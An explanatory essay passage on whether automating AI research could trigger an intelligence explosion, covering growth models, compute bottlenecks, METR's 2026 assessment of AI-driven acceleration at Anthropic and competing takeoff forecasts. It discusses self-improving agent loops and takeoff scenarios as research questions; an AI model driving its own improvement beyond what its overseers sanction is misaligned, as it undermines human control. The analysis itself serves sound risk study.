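How serious it is depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. If they can't change the mix at all, σ is 0.

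Economists usually write total research effort F as

F = [γ E^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

E is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1. The formula needs a special form when σ is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the weights are equal and we increase labour while the number of computers stays the same. Research effort then grows as follows:

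| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour runs into a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the growth equation and work out what an explosion on fixed hardware would require:

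- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, r above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. With equal weights, r would have to be more than 2.
- If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which seems implausible.

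They then estimated σ from 27 observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The first estimate was 2.58, which means that labour and computing power can easily replace each other. The second, from the same data, was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that labour and computing power can hardly replace each other at all.

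The two estimates differ in what they treat as the input to research. One uses raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought far more of it per employee, so by that measure they were replacing labour with computers. The other uses tests of new ideas at close to the size of the best models. As those models grew, the price of each test rose every year, and faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on tests, which means they had no good substitute for them if these tests are the right input to measure.

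We can't tell from the data which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first estimate, but they note that accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that estimate were correct.

The second estimate has a worse problem. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This made the number of full-sized experiments a company could run constant by assumption, even though they were trying to measure the effect of that number.

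Even perfect data from this period might not settle the question, because companies were adding both people and computers. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would multiply labour perhaps a thousandfold, and no company has tried anything like that.

Better researchers could partly get around the bottleneck by choosing experiments more carefully or learning from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a one-time saving doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Eth and Davidson are more hopeful, because better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute that experiments need. But if better algorithms also increase the best models' effective size by the same factor, the number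 of full-sized experiments stays the same.

Data and the computing power to train or run models could also become bottlenecks. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper on elasticities, list these alongside experiments in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

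### When AI does only part of the work

The growth equation also assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose coding takes half of a 100-day project and AI does it ten times faster. The coding now takes 5 days and the rest still takes 50, so the whole project takes 55 days, only 1.8 times faster than before. Even if the coding took no time, the project would finish only twice as fast.

In general, if AI does a share a of the work s times faster, the whole speeds up by

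1/[(1 − a) + a/s].

If 90% of the work is done ten times faster, the whole job is done 5.3 times faster. Making that 90% instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only to 10, because the remaining tenth would still take as long as before. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the parts that don't improve come to dominate the total cost.

People could adapt by shifting their research toward the work that AI does well. They might have AI run many analyses instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Tadepalli represents this with another elasticity of substitution, between research tasks. If this elasticity is zero, automating half of the tasks can at most double research, as in the example. At his preferred value of 0.61, it can raise research to at most about 5.9 times its original level.

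Neither limit is permanent, because AI may take over more of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the work, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. For that, AI has to quickly take on new tasks and quickly get cheaper to run. If it only gets cheaper, the work people still do slows research down. If it takes on new tasks without getting cheaper, the same computers are spread over more work, so each task gets less computing power.

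He finds that the first condition is probably easier to meet. On his central estimate, each doubling of research effort doubles the limit set by human work about 3.5 times, and the condition requires only one doubling. However, his 95% range runs from 0.6 to 8.2 doublings.

The estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining work, and three doublings leave less than 7%. But a task's length may not determine how hard it is for AI. Deciding which of two projects to drop might take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be one of the last tasks to be automated.

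*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that bottlenecks needn't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The analysis includes the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. This kind of explosion is easier to reach than one on fixed hardware, because the number of computers can grow too.

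### What the scaffold loop lacks

A scaffold is software, and Eth and Davidson count improvements to it as part of A. The travel assistant edits its own notes and skills, but its base model stays fixed. Could its r be above 1?

A loop in which an assistant edits its own skills can run faster than the model-building loop. One cycle can take minutes, because the assistant can use a new skill on its next turn. But speed is of little use if the gains shrink. If each edit adds half as much as the last, infinitely many edits add only twice as much as the first, however quickly the assistant makes them.

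While the weights are fixed, the gains have to shrink eventually, because an r above 1 requires A to keep doubling and A has little room to do so. Going from 40 successful bookings in 100 to all 100 is about 1.3 doublings. Cutting a refund from twenty attempts to one is another 4.3, but the assistant can do this only once for each kind of refund. Its notes can reduce the number of words the base model has to process, but they can't make the model cheaper per word or enable it to do something it couldn't do with any instructions.

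A scaffold loop might still start above the threshold. In one version of Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as a system approaches a ceiling, which we can take here to be the best the assistant's base model could do with a perfect scaffold. If the reproduction number starts at 1.5 and stays proportional to the remaining distance, it falls to 1 a third of the way to the ceiling and to 0.75 halfway. The loop would speed up at first and then run down, much like the early jumps and later plateaus in the experiments on self-editing agents.

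Research effort doesn't grow as the equation requires either. In the equation, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. But the assistant's budget is fixed, so a better skill for booking ferries adds to research effort only if the assistant uses what it saves for further improvement. Outside coding, getting better at a task also usually does little to make the assistant better at improving its scaffold, and by Cunningham's rule one weak link weakens the whole loop.

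Running more copies wouldn't remove the ceiling. Tadepalli objects to growth models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A million travel assistants with the same base model would try more things, but they would all fail at any step the model can't do.

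Sharing improvements could, in principle, strengthen the feedback. Burtsev shows that a group can be above the threshold even when none of its members is. Suppose two agents each get 0.6 of a further gain from each of their own improvements and 0.5 from each of the other's. Alone, each is below the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.1. This works only if the shared improvements are new to the agents receiving them and help them improve further. Agents that all copy the same early success soon have nothing new to share. Agents with the same base model also have the same ceiling, so sharing would help them reach it sooner but wouldn't raise it.

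Finally, much of the loop happens outside the software. Suppose the assistant writes a new refund skill in ten minutes and then waits a week to see whether the money arrives. Writing the skill ten times faster would save nine minutes out of a week. A simulated airline could shorten the wait, but the assistant would learn only what the simulation gets right.

A company that trains models can get past the ceiling, because each new base model can do things that no scaffold could get the old one to do. The estimates of r in the table are for this larger loop, which also changes the weights.

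## How strong is the loop inside AI companies?

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, and AI probably accounted for most of the extra speed. These conclusions, which METR reached after eleven weeks inside the company, are the best outside evidence so far on the model-building loop. The published estimates of r mostly use data from years when people did nearly all the research, so they can't be used to measure the loop's current strength. But METR's findings cover only Anthropic, which has kept most of the supporting evidence secret, and a doubling in speed does not show that the loop could keep going without people.

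### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data, including:

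- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models
- the computing power used for training
- records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code that people merged, and spending on running AI agents
- surveys in which each team estimated how much AI helped it.

Anthropic invited METR to do this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work began earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

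It is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and investors like fast progress. But finding fast progress could also oblige Anthropic to take expensive security measures under its own safety policy.

Secrecy is a bigger problem than money. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose only that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster, and McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

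METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the headline figure is the view of most of the people who worked on the project. The staff concede that the public has to rely on their judgement more than it should for a question this important.

A separate arrangement may eventually help. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain kinds of information.

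### Twice as fast at what?

METR relied publicly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index made by the research organisation Epoch AI. Such an index combines many benchmarks into one score, so we can compare models released years apart even when the older tests become too easy. The speed of progress is the slope of the line through successive models' scores. If Anthropic's best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast.

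The answer depends a good deal on how METR draws the line:

| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

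For the overall judgement, "before" means March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports at least two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw scores for three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that someone looking only at the public models could still see a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. The three unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

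All of this concerns well-specified tasks, meaning ones that software or a language model can grade. A model that gets better at fixing a bug with a known test may not get better at deciding which product to build. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, Anthropic's index is a better guide to whether AI can speed up AI research, but a worse guide to progress in general.

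METR said it may also have overstated the acceleration, because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which set a low baseline. It said it may instead have understated the acceleration, because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently and because AECI scores have at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

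METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. To make this estimate, METR had to consider what else could have made Anthropic faster.

METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute to train each model, but it had been doing that for years. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that hiring, new data and research breakthroughs might explain why it started but not how long it has lasted. METR's more detailed reasons for the 80% are redacted.

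Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. The numbers come from interviews and informal Slack polls, and there is reason to distrust them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

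People in general seem to find this question hard. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) also published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its past research, which found that people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

Karthik Tadepalli, whose simulations of the growth model appeared earlier, has a more specific objection. METR ruled out *training* compute, the computing power that goes into the final model. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI let Anthropic's researchers produce ideas faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to buy more computers to test them. He uses a formula from the AI researcher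 Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If labour and the number of computers both double, software progress doubles too. If only labour doubles, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. So AI labour alone produces 46% of the extra speed, and the rest requires the additional computers. Tadepalli's own calculation also puts AI's share below 50%.

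It is fair to say that AI caused Anthropic's whole speed-up, since nobody would have bought the extra computers without it. But any part of the speed-up that came from extra computers could not happen in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. The objection also depends on what Anthropic did with its computers, which Tadepalli is inferring from the company's incentives.

### Did METR contradict Anthropic?

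Anthropic had published a lower assessment shortly before. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it still found no sustained twofold speed-up that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi, the technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Six weeks later, METR announced a figure of about two.

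METR read the private version of the August report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain than the public one. The private version's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that calling this "roughly two" would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

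The exact number matters because Anthropic has made commitments that depend on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the company's safety policy. Anthropic reaches it when:

- overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research
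- AI's automation of research plausibly explains this, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A few days before METR published the review, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

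Some of the remaining difference could come from how the second condition is read. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure of 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. On a strict reading, where AI alone has to double the rate of progress, Anthropic was right to say that this had not happened. If progress only has to double with AI as the main cause, the company was at or very near the threshold. With Tadepalli's share of less than half, AI alone would have raised the pace to less than 1.45 times the old one.

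The two estimates also use different baselines and dates. METR compared the last year with an average over the previous year and a half, while the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered. If Anthropic had an especially good stretch early on, the ratio that counts for the policy is lower than 1.9. METR's data run to October, whereas the August report was about models that existed in July. Anthropic's estimate of slightly below two is therefore consistent with METR's estimate of about two, which is very uncertain.

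### Why the share of code is not the speed of progress

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

This figure describes who typed the code. A team that used to merge 1,000 lines a week could reach an 80% AI share with or without producing more code. If Claude now writes 800 of those lines and people write 200, the team produces as much as before. If people still write 1,000 lines and Claude adds another 4,000, the team produces five times as much.

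The amount of code is more informative than the share. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the standard economic models all imply that a researcher's effective output more than doubled. The increase in research is smaller than the increase in code because coding is only part of the job.

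Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of thinking. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could at most double the amount of code, because thinking would fill the whole day. An eightfold increase therefore means that researchers now use far more code for each hour of thought. In a common model where code and thinking matter equally, output is the square root of their product, so eight times the code with the same amount of thinking gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

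All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase is fourfold, and the same model gives a doubling. AI-written code might well be wordier than human code, and when code takes almost no effort to produce, people will merge things they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. A reader of Kwa's post described a team that could now test more product ideas in code for less money but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person has.

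### Research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure something closer to research. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and a model is not the most trustworthy judge of how much its own family contributes.

Even an accurate figure would not measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). But Claude takes time to do its share, and it also helps people with theirs. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The "leads" figure therefore probably leaves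 out the larger part of the effect.

OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month, announcing that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed a person to step in, so even a very useful system would take up some of its supervisors' time.

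Neither company's measure covers the quality of the research. Kirgis and colleagues assessed it on a small scale in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, before those papers were public. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, had a similar result.

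Two papers are limited evidence, and people who have already answered a question in their own way may judge other answers harshly. Both companies have also released stronger models since. Still, the pattern fits what McCandlish wrote about METR's findings, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An agent can run experiments without being able to tell which ones are worth running. Agents did badly on the part of research that has no automatic grader, so it is risky to generalize from measurements of well-specified tasks to research as a whole.

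### From a faster part to a faster whole

An older example shows that a large improvement to one part of AI development can have a much smaller effect on the whole. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to write programs and automatic tests to choose among them. One of its targets was a piece of code that multiplies large tables of numbers during the training of Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve made this code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

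AlphaEvolve made the multiplication code 23% faster, which cut that code's running time by about 19% and the whole training run by 1%. The code must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the run, so even making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by only about 5%. The 1% saving is worth a lot of money when a training run costs many millions, and it is a real case of a model speeding up the training of its successors. But the feedback was very weak, and a loop made only of such gains would have died out at once.

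Cotra applied this reasoning in reverse, in a three-step argument. If large changes in the parts produce only small changes in the whole, a doubling of Anthropic's overall progress must mean that AI speeds up its researchers by far more than a factor of two.

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the algorithms that make use of it. Suppose they normally contribute equally, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace. For the total to go twice as fast, the algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
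2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the *square* of the improvement, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep the same pace, AI's help has to go on growing, so after several months it needs to be larger still. Cotra settles on about 10 times, and calls this very uncertain.

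She compares the result to every researcher living in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. That factor of ten is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

The agreement does not confirm either figure. Cotra's comes from assuming a model and working backwards, and the second step depends on experiment compute not having sped up as well. If Tadepalli is right that it did, and both inputs rose together, labour would have to increase only threefold, instead of ninefold, for the algorithms to improve three times as fast. The employees' twelvefold figure would then be a large overestimate, which would not be surprising because such surveys tend to run high.

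### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A loop can double the speed of progress without being self-sustaining, as in the earlier sum of shrinking gains. A self-sustaining loop also doubles the speed before reaching much larger multiples, so one year's average can look the same in both cases.

The two sceptical calculations mentioned earlier, both from September 2026, start from how much AI was helping researchers at the time. Cunningham and colleagues multiplied the elasticities along the loop and tentatively found feedback of 9%, about three fifths of the 15% required in their model.

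Naam's factor of five to ten puts the loop much lower, at a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. He also read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while scores on other benchmarks were rising quickly. A key part of the loop is weak if models are improving mainly on tests and not on the work that improves models.

METR's assessment came out two months after both calculations, so neither could account for it. If AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers more than these economists and Naam assumed, both estimates should be higher. A modest increase would change the economists' conclusion, because feedback 1.7 times as strong would reach 15%. Naam's conclusion would hold up under a larger error.

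Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the growth model, probably gives the best answer to this kind of scepticism in *Updates from METR report* (2026), though he is not replying to Naam. He divides the loop into three stages and considers what we can learn about each from METR's findings.

- Better models supply more research labour. Davidson thinks that this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour.
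- More labour increases total research effort. Here he changed his mind only slightly. Progress has doubled without running into a shortage of computing power, which he takes to rule out the most pessimistic views of the compute bottleneck. But the bottleneck could still appear later, and he always found that version more plausible.
- More effort produces better models. Part of the recent speed-up seems to have come from AI progress simply being easier than expected, for example because of gains from reinforcement learning. That suggests somewhat higher returns to effort.

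Davidson adds that a sceptic can't reject all three. If progress has doubled and AI labour did not cause it, then research effort must have produced more progress than people thought, which strengthens the last stage instead of the first. This is a good point, but a sceptic could still answer that progress hasn't doubled, and METR's analyses give figures as low as 1.1.

He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. METR measured how much AI helps researchers now, whereas the strength of the loop depends on how much *more* the next improvement will help. Similarly, a better microscope may double a biology lab's pace without helping anyone build the next microscope.

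METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months, and found no evidence of significant ones. It warns that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it may be missing something important. Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

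Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about Davidson's second stage. If labour alone doubled Anthropic's progress, labour can replace computing power to a considerable extent, and the case for an explosion on fixed hardware gets stronger. If Anthropic was expanding its experiment compute at the same time, the past year was not a test of labour alone. Yearly figures for that compute would do much to settle the question. METR asked for data of this kind, but the public version doesn't include what it learned about experiment compute.

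## Why do forecasts of rapid takeoff disagree?

Forecasts of rapid takeoff disagree because forecasters predict different events and trust different evidence. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expected AI to become able to replace human AI researchers during 2027. That spring, a panel of experts had given a median date of 2050 for AI that beats strong professionals at every kind of desk job. Both forecasts could come true if automating AI research does little to speed up everything else. But the AI Futures Project thinks AI might get from the first milestone to the second in months, and most of the panel evidently disagrees.

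### What each forecast predicts

The biggest change since October came in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published five days after METR's findings on Anthropic. It mainly forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers without any AI. The forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows down. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the same event is slightly less likely than not in 2027. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they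 be?* (2026) treats a date that early as an outlier even among people who worry about such disasters.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. This September paper, whose writers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, defines an explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. It gives no date for one, and its writers consider one far from certain, according to Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026). It does say that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a target rather than a forecast: an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

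Larger groups tend to give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median dates are conditional on that agreement.

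Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus. A "weakly general" system there has to pass a few tests, including a conversation test and an old video game, and a "general" system has to pass harder ones, such as putting together a model car. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which collected answers from 1,580 published AI researchers in December 2024 but did not release them until September 2026.

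| Who, and when | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| The same | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Below 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI does research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 (tentative) |
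| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| The same | "General" AI | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same | People could automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at all desk jobs | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

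The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave dates 56 years apart for two events that sound almost the same, and the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are only 23 years apart. Crowd forecasts also change a lot. An undated snapshot of the same two Metaculus questions shows forecasts of September 2027 and November 2030.

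Most of these forecasts are about when AI will reach some level, not how long a takeoff would last. An older copy of the Metaculus forecasts, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, from early 2025, included an estimate of about 42 months from weakly general AI to superintelligence, which is a moderate takeoff in the terms we used earlier.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviews are often taken for a forecast, but a risk can be severe without being likely. All but two researchers were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research,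 but they disagreed about when it would happen and how fast, and the academics were more sceptical than the people at leading companies. One researcher said of the singularity, "I view it as an event horizon", because they couldn't see what lay beyond it.

The figure of 20 deserves some caution. The interviewers invited 182 people and 25 agreed, ten of whom came through personal networks and recommendations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reads a chart in the interview paper as showing that 14 of the 25 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk.

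### Will the gains compound?

People who expect an intelligence explosion must believe that AI will add to research faster than research gets harder. Chan and colleagues point out that once AI does all the work, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at the central estimates from past data and no other bottleneck appeared.

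Thorstad's case against rapid takeoff relies heavily on the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Computer chips are a standard example. By 2014, keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

But people who expect an explosion can also cite the chip data. The research workforce grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. If the chips had been the researchers, the workforce would have grown much faster than the problem got harder. So a sceptic has to show that research gets harder fast enough to offset the growth of an AI workforce.

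Naam's September essay draws its evidence for this from AI development. Companies have kept up a fairly steady pace of progress only by spending exponentially more, so better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. The best reply, if it is right, is METR's finding that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace, mostly thanks to AI.

Much of the November shift in forecasts depends on that finding. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They concluded that the model was wrong, but someone who trusted it more could conclude that METR's figure was too high. At the low end of METR's range, AI alone would have sped up progress by only about a quarter.

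OpenAI then published its own data on 18 November, too late for the AI Futures Project's update. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch's own figure for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, although progress was already quick in Epoch's period and the two indexes may not match exactly. These figures are a good reason not to treat Anthropic's pace as the industry's, but they don't refute METR, since the companies may really differ.

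### Do results on tests carry over to research?

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, has probably influenced more takeoff forecasts than any other measurement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

Forecasting a date from the time-horizon trend requires a starting point, a doubling time and an endpoint. At an 80% success rate, the horizon reached about four hours in early 2026. If AI can take over coding when the horizon reaches a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings.

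- If each doubling takes four months, nine of them take three years.
- If each takes five and a half months, they take just over four years.
- If the first takes four months and each one is 10% shorter than the one before, they take about two years.
- If the finish line is three working years instead of one, the four-month path takes about six months longer.

In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimated doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to four and lowered the horizon required for automated coding from three years to one, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, the group had written in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that extrapolating time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which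 horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does, and people strongly disagree about whether the doubling time will shrink. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

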